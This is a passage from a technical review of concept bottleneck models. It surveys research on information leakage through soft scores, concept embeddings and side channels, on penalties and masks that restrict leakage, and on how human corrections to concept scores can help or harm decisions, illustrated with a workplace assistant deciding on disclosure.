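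Lockhart and colleagues also tried to keep uncertainty without leakage. They ran the encoder repeatedly with random units switched off, rounded the scores each time and averaged the rounded results. On an odd-or-even digit task whose concept labels carried no information, this model's accuracy was 50.2%, which is chance. Averaging the unrounded scores instead gave an accuracy of 64.9%.

Havasi and colleagues measured what hard scores cost on the bird photographs. They counted a bird's concepts as correct only if the model got all 112 right at once:

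| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with the smallest concept weight named the species correctly for 82.1% of birds but almost never got a bird's full list of concepts right. The hard model was about three percentage points less accurate on species than the best soft model. That probably understates the loss from using hard concepts, because the hard models' head had a hidden layer and the soft models' head was linear. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) trained its own versions and reported accuracies on the birds of 64.4% for a hard independent model, 70.8% for a soft joint model and 91.9% for an ordinary network.

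Independent training also lowers accuracy on text. On a dataset of short news articles sorted by topic, Moreau and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy for an independently trained model with soft scores and 90.6% for an ordinary network.

Both datasets used by Havasi and colleagues had complete concept sets, so missing concepts can't explain the gap there. They attribute it to encoders that predict each concept separately. Suppose a message leaves it unclear whether the colleague has agreed to the disclosure, and that agreement would mean there is no breach of privacy. The encoder gives consent and privacy breach 0.5 each. If the model draws the two separately, a quarter of its draws will contain both consent and a breach, which is impossible. Unlike a head that receives only yes or no, a soft head can learn what a pair of 0.5s usually means.

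Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in order, and each prediction takes account of the ones already drawn:

P(c₁, …, c_k | x) = P(c₁ | x) · P(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · P(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_(k−1))

If the model draws "consented" first, it can then put the probability of a breach near zero. This lets it record how values depend on one another, which the plain design cannot do. Correcting one concept also affects others, including those drawn earlier. When someone sets "privacy breach" to yes, the model gives less weight to draws in which the colleague consented. The method takes more computing time. On hospital records with 22 concepts, one pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

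### Sufficient and minimal representations

Hard scores protect the head from extra information but leave that information in the encoder's output. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to remove it from the output itself. They start from a distinction in statistics. Let z_j be the number the model holds for concept j before converting it into a score. It is sufficient if it contains everything there is to know about the concept's label, and minimal if it also contains nothing else:

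I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

This means that someone who already knows the true label learns nothing more about the input x from z_j. The four scores in the coin-flip case (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9) are sufficient because each identifies its label, but they aren't minimal because 0.1 and 0.3 share a label and still reveal different decisions. The usual concept loss requires only sufficiency, so z_j could encode the whole input and still satisfy it, as Almudévar and colleagues point out.

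Their minimal concept bottleneck model trains its parts together to maximise an objective with three terms:

log q(y | z) + β · Σ_j log q(c_j | z_j) − γ · Σ_j KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) )

The first term rewards correct decisions and the second rewards correct concepts, as in ordinary joint training. The new third term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. It compares p(z_j | x), the distribution the encoder produces from the input, with q(z_j | c_j), the distribution that an added representation head predicts from the true concept label alone. If the label is enough to predict z_j, then z_j contains no information beyond the label.

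The penalty is a bound on the extra information, as this identity shows, with averages taken over the data:

I(Z_j; X | C_j) = average KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ) − average KL( p(z_j | c_j) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) )

The second average can't be negative, so the extra information is at most the first average, which is the penalty. Reducing the penalty to zero would remove all the extra information.

### Why the penalty is a squared error

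The encoder computes a number f_j(x) and adds random noise to it, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. For a yes-or-no concept, the representation head predicts a normal distribution with the same variance, centred on a target g(c_j) of +3 for yes and −3 for no. For two normal distributions with variances s² (encoder) and t² (representation head), the divergence is

KL = ½ · [ s²/t² + (f_j(x) − g(c_j))²/t² − 1 + ln(t²/s²) ]

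With both variances equal to 1, the first term cancels the −1 and the logarithm is zero, which leaves ½ · (f_j(x) − g(c_j))². So the penalty pulls the score of every request without consent towards −3 and the score of every request with consent towards +3.

The consent scores of 0.02 and 0.40 correspond to logits of −3.9 and −0.4. Neither colleague consented, so the target is −3 for both, and the penalties are 0.4 and 3.4. A squared error is lowest only at the target, whereas the ordinary concept loss keeps falling as the logit becomes more negative. The ordinary loss hardly distinguishes −5 from −8, so a model can store information in that difference.

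The noise also keeps the head from exploiting tiny differences between scores. If teammates average −2.95 and everyone else averages −3.05, a single score with noise of variance 1 contains only about 0.002 bits of information about who is asking, so the head can learn almost nothing from it.

The penalty cannot remove the encoder's uncertainty from the score, or anything that correlates with that uncertainty. Suppose a message makes it 40% likely that the colleague agreed. The target is +3 if the colleague agreed and −3 if not, so the score that minimises the expected squared error is 0.4·3 − 0.6·3 = −0.6. An ambiguous request and a plain refusal of consent can therefore have the same label but different scores.

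### Results of the minimal model

Almudévar and colleagues tested the design on five image datasets. In each one, they withheld some facts that help with the decision and checked whether the representation contained them anyway. In MPI3D, for instance, the model has to name an object's shape. Its concepts are the object's colour and size, the camera height and the background colour, and the withheld fact is the object's horizontal position. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the withheld facts that the representation removes, beyond what the true concept labels remove. Three of the datasets show the range of results, in percent:

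| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Autoregressive | 28.2 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 75.5 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
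| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The other baselines were concept embedding models, energy-based models and stochastic models, which learn how concepts vary together. None of them leaked consistently less than a plain bottleneck. The minimal model also removed information irrelevant to the task. A plain bottleneck's representation reduced uncertainty about an MPI3D object's vertical position by 7.4%, while the minimal model's did not reduce it at any penalty strength. Concept accuracy on the birds fell only slightly under the strong penalty, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

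The strong penalty worked perfectly on MPI3D, but it removed almost no leakage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that varied images need a more capable encoder. The encoder's uncertainty may also contribute. Every model detected the MPI3D concepts with 100% accuracy, so there was no uncertainty to leak, whereas concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85%. An encoder that scores harm or consent from a written request will often be unsure, so its situation is closer to CIFAR-10.

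On MPI3D, the autoregressive model has high leakage but low accuracy because it rounds after the representation. The withheld fact stays in the representation and never reaches the decision. The model's accuracy is almost the same as the minimal model's under a strong penalty, so hard scores worked about as well for a developer who only wants the decision to depend on the named concepts. The minimal model's advantage is that the underlying number is also free of leakage, so people can read it and the head can use it without rounding.

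Almudévar and colleagues also corrected concepts one after another, starting with those the model was least sure of. In plain bottlenecks, correcting more concepts sometimes raised the error. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty did best when some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal dataset AwA2, where every model leaked little, the methods hardly differed. The value to insert for a correction is also obvious in a minimal model (+3 or −3), whereas correcting a standard bottleneck that uses logits means using a percentile of its past scores.

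A developer still has to choose the strength γ, and can't measure leakage about facts that nobody has listed. The paper proposes proxies for leakage that need only the concept labels and the representation. One proxy measures whether the representations of different concepts are more closely related than the labels are. Its rank correlation with measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90 across the five datasets.

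### Other penalties, including one tested on text

Moreau and colleagues penalise leakage about the decision directly by estimating the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) during training and adding a squared version of it to the loss. They don't set negative values to zero before squaring, so a score that carries too little information about the decision is also penalised. On the news items with pictures, the extra loss cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 98.0%. On the short news articles, their full design had a CTL of 0.005 and an accuracy of 90.6%, the same accuracy as the ordinary network and four percentage points higher than independent training.

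This is the most encouraging result for values, since the inputs are text and the scores remain soft. But a model trained to lower its CTL will do well on CTL, and the penalty misses whatever CTL misses. The design kept improving as its scores were corrected, which is better evidence that each score is restricted to its concept.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise all the information that the concepts carry about the input, I(X; C), instead of only the part that the labels don't explain. In a soft joint model on the birds, this reduced an impurity score from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised species accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%. It's doubtful that the penalty works by reducing this information, because plain bottlenecks retained less of it during training than the penalised versions did. They conclude that the concepts have to gain useful information before being compressed, but the experiment doesn't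 rule out that some other change to the training caused the gains.

### Limiting which concepts can affect which decisions

A developer can also cut connections between concepts and decisions. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the trained head with lists, generated by GPT-4, of the concepts that matter for each class. The bottleneck model's confidence in a class is the sum of the scores for the concepts on that class's list. Two classes with identical lists therefore always get the same confidence, however the encoder adjusts its scores.

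Their labeling method would be a poor choice for values, however. During training, an image is labeled only with concepts from its correct class's list. For the workplace assistant, this could mean marking a request as harmful only if it ought to be refused, so the harm score would partly be a copy of the verdict.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps a trained head but masks it. The developer fills in a table with a row for each concept and a column for each class, and a zero removes that connection from the network. A second table controls which concepts may influence each other. The main leakage test used small pictures of clothing with eight concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all fall under "Tops", so a model that used only the true labels could be right at most 60% of the time. A plain bottleneck was right 91.2% of the time. The researchers then tried the two tables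 separately and together, with soft scores throughout:

| Constraints | Accuracy | Excess over 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts only | 90.3% | 30.3 |
| Between concepts only, with exclusive groups | 67.6% | 7.6 |
| From concepts to classes only | 57.3% | 0 |
| Both, with exclusive groups | 57.1% | 0 |

An exclusive group is a set of concepts whose scores must add up to 1, such as "Clothes" and "Goods". Exclusivity helped a good deal, but only the masks from concepts to classes brought accuracy below the 60% ceiling, and this doesn't prove that the masks stopped all leakage. The "Tops" score alone could in principle separate the three garments by taking a slightly different value for each, and a model that leaks a little in this way could still score under 60% if it misclassifies other pictures.

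Masks are useful when an assistant makes several decisions. A developer could let consent to disclose an illness affect the decision about disclosing it, and remove the connection between that consent and the decision about salaries. Masks would not help in the original disclosure example, because it has only one decision and harm, privacy breach and consent all bear on it, so there is no connection to remove.

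*Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges small bottlenecks in a tree, where each class depends only on the concepts along its own path. This makes it harder to get good accuracy from meaningless concepts. If an image's representation has d dimensions, a flat bottleneck needs a number of random concepts proportional to d to keep the classes separable. A tree with m branching points needs about m times as many, because each branching point needs its own set.

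*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) instead uses decision trees to confine leakage. The method first fits a tree to the true yes-or-no labels. At the end of each branch, it then fits a second tree that may use soft scores for the concepts on that branch, and keeps this tree only if it separates the remaining cases better. An auditor can see which cases depend on soft scores and how many bits each split on those scores contributes.

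### When a concept is missing

Restricting a score can't supply a fact that the concept list omits, such as whether the person asking shares an office with a colleague whose illness is infectious. Suppose 100 people make otherwise identical requests, and 20 of them share the office and ought to be told. With clean scores, the head does best by refusing everyone, which is wrong for those 20. A leaky model might do better by raising or lowering the harm score according to whether the person shares the office. A successful restriction would remove that advantage, as it did on MPI3D, where accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%.

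*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports results on the clothing data with three more concepts, which describe the season in which people wear each item. With all eleven concepts, the true concept labels determine the class completely. With the original eight, the masked model was 34 percentage points less accurate than a plain bottleneck. Adding the three concepts raised the masked model's accuracy from 57.1% to 92.3%, against 92.0% for a plain bottleneck with the same eleven.

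## Concept embeddings, side channels and the case for allowing leakage

The masked clothing model recovered its accuracy because someone knew that the missing concepts described seasons and had labels for them. The developer of the workplace assistant may not know what the list of values leaves out. Several designs address this problem by deliberately letting extra information reach the head, either inside each concept's representation or through unlabeled units next to the concepts.

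### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept a pair of vectors in place of a single number. In a concept embedding model, the consent concept would work like this:

1. A neural network turns the request into a vector of general features, h.
2. Two small layers each turn h into a vector of m numbers. One vector, c⁺, represents "the colleague consented", and the other, c⁻, represents "the colleague did not consent".
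3. A scoring function takes both vectors and computes the concept score, ĉ = σ(w·[c⁺, c⁻] + b).
4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to the score: ĉ·c⁺ + (1 − ĉ)·c⁻.
5. The head receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts side by side and computes the decision.

The concept predictor and the head are trained together, and the concept loss applies only to the scores. The bird models used m = 16, so their heads received 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts.

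Suppose m is 2, c⁺ is (2, 0.5), c⁻ is (−1, 0.3) and the consent score is 0.1. The mixed vector is then (−0.7, 0.32). If someone corrects the score to 1, the head receives (2, 0.5) instead.

Both vectors depend on the request, so the encoder can store extra information in them. When a teammate asks, c⁻ might be (−1, 0.9) instead of (−1, 0.3). Even if the consent score is exactly 0 for everyone, the head can use the second number to treat teammates differently. Rounding the score prevented this leakage in the plain bottleneck, but it doesn't change the vectors.

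A head with so much other information may hardly depend on the scores, in which case correcting them would change very little. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly corrected scores during training, a method they call RandInt. For each concept in each training example, RandInt has a 25% chance of replacing the score with the true label. If the colleague did consent, this replacement turns the mixed vector into c⁺, so an error in the final decision adjusts c⁺ but not c⁻. This trains the head to decide from the vector that a human correction would select.

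The design did well on accuracy:

| Task | Ordinary network | Soft bottleneck | Concept embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is exactly one of two concepts true? | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 73.4% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| Faces, 6 of 8 attributes labeled | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.6% |

The face task has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight yes-or-no attributes, and the models had no labels for two of the attributes. The task in the top row follows the same rule as the draft-message check. A linear head that uses the true labels can get at most 75% of the cases in that task right. The concept embedding model also had a linear head, so its vectors must have supplied information beyond the two labels.

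The bird model showed signs of this too. Its vectors for "has white wings" formed one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without, and within each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together. The model also lost little accuracy when the researchers set a few concepts to the wrong value. They suggest that even the wrong vector carried useful information about the species. Tolerating such mistakes is useful when classifying birds, but if an assistant reaches the same decision whether someone sets the consent concept to true or false, it isn't basing that decision on consent.

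### What the vectors carry

The concept loss penalizes a wrong score but doesn't directly limit the mixed vector, which is what the head uses, so Parisini and colleagues looked for leakage in the vectors themselves. They could not use their usual leakage scores, because estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of dimensions grows, and a vector therefore can't be compared fairly with a yes-or-no label. Instead they measured how much of the uncertainty about the decision a concept's mixed vector removes, as a share of the total, and compared that share across models.

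Task accuracy was closely associated with this share but not with concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues conclude that concept embedding models rely heavily on leakage for their success. They also cite an earlier result on the bird dataset, where removing up to 90% of the concepts from training left accuracy essentially unchanged. An assistant of this kind might be just as accurate if its developer removed consent from its list of concepts.

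They also found leakage between concepts. A heavier concept loss usually reduces this leakage in a plain bottleneck. In concept embedding models, a heavier concept loss and more frequent random corrections reduced leakage in the scores but increased the information each vector carried about the other concepts. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since the measure does not subtract the association between the true labels. Still, an auditor who checked only the displayed scores for harm, privacy breach and consent could see leakage fall and miss its rise in the vectors.

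Random corrections can also cause a form of leakage that Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. They describe c⁺ as aligned when the concept is really present, and c⁻ as aligned when it is absent. A correction always selects the aligned vector. Training with random corrections therefore rewards a model for storing more information about the decision in aligned vectors than in unaligned ones. The measure, averaged over concepts, is

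[I(aligned c⁺; Y) − I(unaligned c⁺; Y) + I(aligned c⁻; Y) − I(unaligned c⁻; Y)] / H(Y)

Alignment leakage appeared in the bird data and in an artificial table of numbers, but not in two sets of artificial images or in photographs of skin lesions. It was stronger when the concept loss was weighted heavily and random corrections were frequent.

This makes it harder to interpret a successful correction. If someone sets consent to 1 and the assistant's decision improves, the improvement may come from the fact of consent or from other hints about the right decision that the encoder stored in c⁺. Parisini and colleagues think concept embedding models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

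### Unlabeled units beside the named ones

A hybrid model keeps one score for each concept and adds a set of unlabeled units, z, so the head computes its decision from both: ŷ = f(ĉ, z). The spare unit that Mahinpei and colleagues tried was a small version of this. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes several related designs. In one, a second predictor uses the network's general features and adds its output to the prediction made from the concepts. Another adds extra directions and then tries to match them to concepts that people can name. Some language models with a concept layer also have unnamed concepts.

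All of these have a side channel, a path from the input to the decision that does not pass through the named concepts. Suppose the side channel adds a number s to the assistant's refusal logit. With the scores from the original example, the named values give a logit of 1.5 and a refusal probability of 0.82. For someone who shares an office with an infectious colleague, the unlabeled units might set s to −2. The logit then falls to −0.5 and the refusal probability to 0.38, so the assistant discloses the illness. The displayed scores are the same as for any other request.

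Leakage scores can miss a side channel completely. Skirzyński and colleagues computed the concepts-task leakage score for several designs, with one training run each. A plain bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and an energy-based model only 0.0017. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

A more direct test is to switch the side channel off. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that hybrid, residual and concept embedding models all fit one formula:

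p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

with the sum running over all values of the concepts c and the side channel z. In what they call bottleneck mode, p(z | x) becomes p(z), the average distribution of z over the training data. The side channel then contains nothing about the particular input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the proportion of cases in which the decision stays the same.

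If s is −2 for one request in ten and 0 for the rest, bottleneck mode gives a refusal probability of 0.9·0.82 + 0.1·0.38, or about 0.77, for every request with the scores above. Only the person who shares the office gets a different decision, so the independence score is 90%.

Debot and Marra found that existing designs rely heavily on their side channels when developers train them only for accuracy. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two modes reduced this reliance and improved the response to corrections. They also point out that a linear head may need its side channel even when the concept list is complete, as it would with the draft-message rule. A developer who chooses a linear head to make the decision easy to follow may therefore make the model depend more on the side channel, which nobody can read.

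Hybrid models have a further problem, which is that correcting a concept normally leaves the unlabeled units as they were. If those units also encode whether the colleague consented, they will contradict the correction. Marcou and colleagues address this by modelling the concept logits z_c and the extra units z_r together as one normal distribution. When someone sets the concept logits to new values, the expected values of the extra units change to

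μ_r + Σ_rc · Σ_cc⁻¹ · (new z_c − μ_c)

where μ_r and μ_c are the means before the correction, Σ_cc describes how the concepts vary together and Σ_rc how the extra units vary with them. With one concept of variance 1 and one extra unit whose covariance with it is 0.5, raising the consent logit by 4 raises the extra unit by 2. This keeps the two parts more consistent, though it does not show what the extra unit represents.

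### The argument that some leakage is necessary

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the concept embedding paper, argues in the 2026 defence of leakage that removing all of it would make these models useless for most real tasks.

The argument for allowing leakage begins with incomplete concept sets. Asking a language model to propose the concepts is cheaper than paying people to label them, but the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concept lists are incomplete too. By definition, a perfectly clean representation of the concepts cannot contain the missing information, I(Y; X | C), which is what the input X reveals about the label Y beyond the concepts C. The developer must either accept the loss of accuracy or let this information through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga considers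 the loss unacceptable, citing studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

The proposal is to control leakage so that it does no damage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual part Rᵢ, and if two conditions hold.

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

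Here R is all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency means the residual parts hold everything about the decision that the concept labels lack. In the disclosure example, they would have to record the shared office and the infection risk. Localisation means the consent score adds as much to the rest of the bottleneck as the consent label adds to the other labels. If the residual units also recorded consent, the score would add almost nothing and the condition would fail.

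To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for decisions made with every concept corrected:

L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x) with all concepts set to c), y )

If the head is flexible enough, and if corrections leave R alone, the lowest value this loss can reach for a given encoder is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The term H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. Random corrections during training have a similar effect because they often give the head true labels, and independent training is the extreme case because it gives the head only true labels.

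The loss does not directly require localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and storing consent in the residual units is redundant once the head has the true consent label. In support of this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss but overwrote 22 of its units with true concept labels when computing L_int. Those units came to track their concepts fairly well. Given one bird with a concept and one without it, the concept's unit scored the first bird higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

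The two conditions do not guarantee that corrections reduce error. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the response to corrections also depends on the head. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) have since proved that corrections can increase error even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

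### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment used the bird photographs with most of the concepts removed. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly kept 7 of the 28 groups of attributes, which left 22 concepts. A leaky hybrid with those 22 scores and 500 unlabeled units, trained with L_int, identified 73.3% of the birds. A non-leaky bottleneck with the same 22 concepts and independent training identified 47.6%.

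The hybrid's concept scores were about as good as the non-leaky model's, at 93.7% and 93.9% on the measure that gave 81% above. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the two models' linear heads by listing the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's top five were also in the non-leaky model's top five, although the hybrid had 522 units. Two non-leaky models from different training runs shared 4.45. A hybrid without L_int shared only 2.01.

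This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts in much the same way as a clean one. It is weaker evidence that missing concepts were the reason for the clean model's poor accuracy. Marcou and colleagues used the same 22-concept task, as well as an animal task with 9 of 85 concepts, and they also trained a linear head on the true labels:

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
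|---|---|---|
| Linear head on true labels | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Marcou and colleagues' residual model | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

With correct labels, the 22 bird concepts are enough to identify 84.9% of the birds. The hard bottleneck scores 37 points lower because it gets concepts wrong, whereas the missing concepts and the simple head together account for only 15 points of error. Much of the benefit of leakage on this task may therefore come from compensating for badly detected concepts, a problem that a better encoder could also reduce.

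The animal task supports the argument from incompleteness more clearly. Both leaky models beat the head with perfect labels by more than 15 points, so they must have used information that the nine concepts do not contain. The bird task also provides some evidence of this, because Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid did better after several corrections than the non-leaky model did with all 22 concepts corrected.

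The extra loss, L_int, matters more as the side channel gets larger. With 20 extra units, Marcou and colleagues' model responded to corrections whether or not training included L_int. With 500 units and no L_int, correcting the concepts barely changed its accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the extra units at random during training on a set of scene photographs with only about 20 examples per class. This was meant to keep the extra units from memorizing examples and to make the head rely on the concepts.

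### Applying the argument to values

Any visible feature that helps to identify a bird is a legitimate reason for the answer, so it matters little if the 500 units use features that nobody named. A value judgment, however, can depend on factors that people would forbid. In the disclosure example, the side channel subtracted 2 from the logit because the person shared an office with an infectious colleague. It could also subtract 2 because the person was a senior manager. The assistant would display the same scores for harm, privacy breach and consent either way, so a user who saw only those scores could not tell which factor had led to the disclosure.

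Sufficiency makes this problem worse. Suppose that, among cases with the same three concept labels, the people who labeled the training data approved disclosure to senior managers 90% of the time and to junior staff 10% of the time. If the two groups made equal numbers of requests, the requester's rank carries 0.53 bits of information about the decision beyond those labels. Sufficiency requires the unlabeled units to hold that information, and L_int rewards the model for storing it there. Both treat a value missing from the concept list the same way as a prejudice in the labels, because each is information that predicts the decision.

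Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts like this can violate fairness and privacy, but considers them a general weakness of neural networks. A strict bottleneck could still pass on some of the prejudice through wrong consent scores, but an auditor can check those scores against the labels. The auditor can't do this for the 500 unlabeled units.

The unlabeled units could still contribute a lot despite the overlap in top weights. Each concept score is at most 1, so five concepts with a weight of 1 can add at most 5 to a species' total. Five hundred units with weights of 0.1 and values of 0.5 would add 25, and none of them would appear in the top five. The accuracy figures suggest the contribution was large. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the non-leaky model 47.6%, so the two models must have given different answers for at least a quarter of the birds, even though their concept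 scores were about equally good.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts also explains its decisions only in part. Experts often give partial explanations, and people still find them useful. On this view, the leaky model explains its decisions at least as well and is far more accurate, so there is little reason to choose the non-leaky one.

This reply is right about explaining why an answer is correct, since neither model's concept list includes every relevant fact. But a non-leaky model's scores include everything the head used. If a non-leaky assistant refuses to tell someone about an infectious colleague in the same office, that person can see that three scores and their weights produced the refusal, and can object that infection risk should be on the list. If a leaky assistant refuses, the person cannot tell whether the displayed values were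 the reason. The reply is therefore convincing where the main concern is a wrong answer, as in identifying birds, but much less so where the people affected need to know the grounds for a decision in order to dispute them.

A developer could try to get some of the benefits of each approach by running the assistant with and without its side channel on every request. When the two decisions agree, the named values are enough to produce the outcome. When they differ, the assistant could pass the request to a person. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the list of values needs revising.

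In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect missing concepts, so that developers can add them to the list instead of leaving them in a side channel. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. Going underground brings the traveller closer to both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

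The method compares the named concepts with unnamed features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activations. Two named concepts r and l conflict with an unnamed feature j when

sign(sim(r, l)) ≠ sign(sim(r, j) · sim(l, j))

where sim measures how similar two directions are, giving more weight to differences that affect the decision. In 50 simulations, this measure was higher on a round Earth, where depth changes the distances, than on a flat one, where it does not. An ordinary measure of similarity did not distinguish the two. The researchers also detected such conflicts in real language and image tasks, and adding the missing concept made the named concepts fit together better. For an assistant that decides about disclosure, the unnamed feature could turn out to be infection risk or the requester's rank, and a person would have to work out which it was before deciding whether it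 belonged on the list.

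## What happens when a person corrects a concept score

Correcting a concept score is easier when the head takes scores between 0 and 1, because "yes" has an obvious value. The head in the first disclosure example worked this way. Someone overwrote a consent score of 0.1 with 1, and the refusal probability fell from 0.82 to 0.32. Many bottlenecks pass logits to the head instead, and "yes" then has no obvious value because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit.

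### Choosing the number to insert

The usual workaround, which goes back to Koh and colleagues, takes the number from the training data. The developer runs the encoder on every training example, collects its logits for the concept, and finds their 5th and 95th percentiles. A correction to "no" inserts the 5th percentile, and a correction to "yes" inserts the 95th. Marcou and colleagues write the rule in terms of the predicted probabilities, with c as the corrected label and q as a percentile:

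p = (1 − c)·q₀.₀₅ + c·q₀.₉₅

They then convert p back to a logit.

Almudévar and colleagues object that this procedure has no sound basis. To make a correction, the developer needs to know the distribution of logits for a given label, p(z | c), but a standard bottleneck learns only to predict the label from the logit. The logit may also contain other information about the input, in which case the label alone can't determine it. Inverting the logistic function doesn't solve the problem, because the inverse is ill-defined at 0 and 1, the only values a yes-or-no correction uses.

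The percentiles are finite, but they aren't derived from Bayes' rule, p(z | c) = p(c | z)·p(z) / p(c), under which the probability of a logit z given the concept value c depends on how common z is. Suppose colleagues consented in only 4% of the training requests, and the encoder gives all of those requests higher logits than the rest. The 95th percentile then falls on a request without consent, so correcting the score to "yes" inserts a logit that the encoder uses for "no".

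Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a correction can move the logit the wrong way. If the encoder already gives consent a logit of 3.5, and the correction sets it to the 95th percentile, which is 3, then confirming that the colleague consented lowers the logit.

Heads that take yes-or-no concepts avoid all this. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear head of a bird model with a set of small decision trees that use rounded concepts. Before any corrections, the trees were 75.9% accurate and the linear head was 79.8% accurate, but the trees were more accurate after corrections to as few as three groups of up to three concepts. The researchers credit both the yes-or-no values and a better choice of which concepts to check, so the experiment doesn't isolate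 the effect of the percentiles.

### A right correction that causes a wrong decision

A correction can turn a right decision into a wrong one even when the inserted number is sound. For example, an assistant might be meant to disclose the reason for a colleague's absence if the colleague has agreed, and refuse otherwise. Its consent score is always 0 or 1, and one score in ten is wrong because the encoder scores sarcastic messages by their literal meaning. The model also has an unlabeled unit that detects sarcasm, and the head has learned to reverse the consent score whenever this unit is on, so it reverses a corrected score too.

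| Colleague consented | Consent score | Sarcasm unit | Decision | Decision after correcting the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | off | disclose | disclose |
| yes | 0 | on | disclose | refuse |
| no | 0 | off | refuse | refuse |
| no | 1 | on | refuse | disclose |

Before anyone corrects a score, every decision is right. When a person corrects a wrong score, the sarcasm unit stays on, so the head reverses the corrected score and the assistant does the opposite of what it should. Correcting all the wrong scores raises the decision error rate from 0% to 10%.

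If half of all colleagues consent, and sarcasm is equally common among those who do and those who don't, this model meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. Sufficiency holds because the consent label already determines the decision, so the unlabeled unit can't add any information. Localisation holds because, once the unit's state is known, the consent score gives one full bit of information about the decision, the same amount as the true label.

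Real models are unlikely to fail in such a simple way. A network that can detect sarcasm would normally use that ability to improve the consent score, since the concept loss rewards that. But the head learns from the encoder's actual scores, including the mistakes, and can come to depend on them in more complicated ways. Verghese and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the damage from corrections. A correction changes the score but not the side channel, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training.

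### How much harm a correction can do

Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the model's average loss after those concepts receive their true labels and R_∅ is its average loss with no corrections. The unlabeled units keep their values throughout. Endpoint harm is the harm from correcting every named concept, and partial harm is the harm from correcting only some of them.

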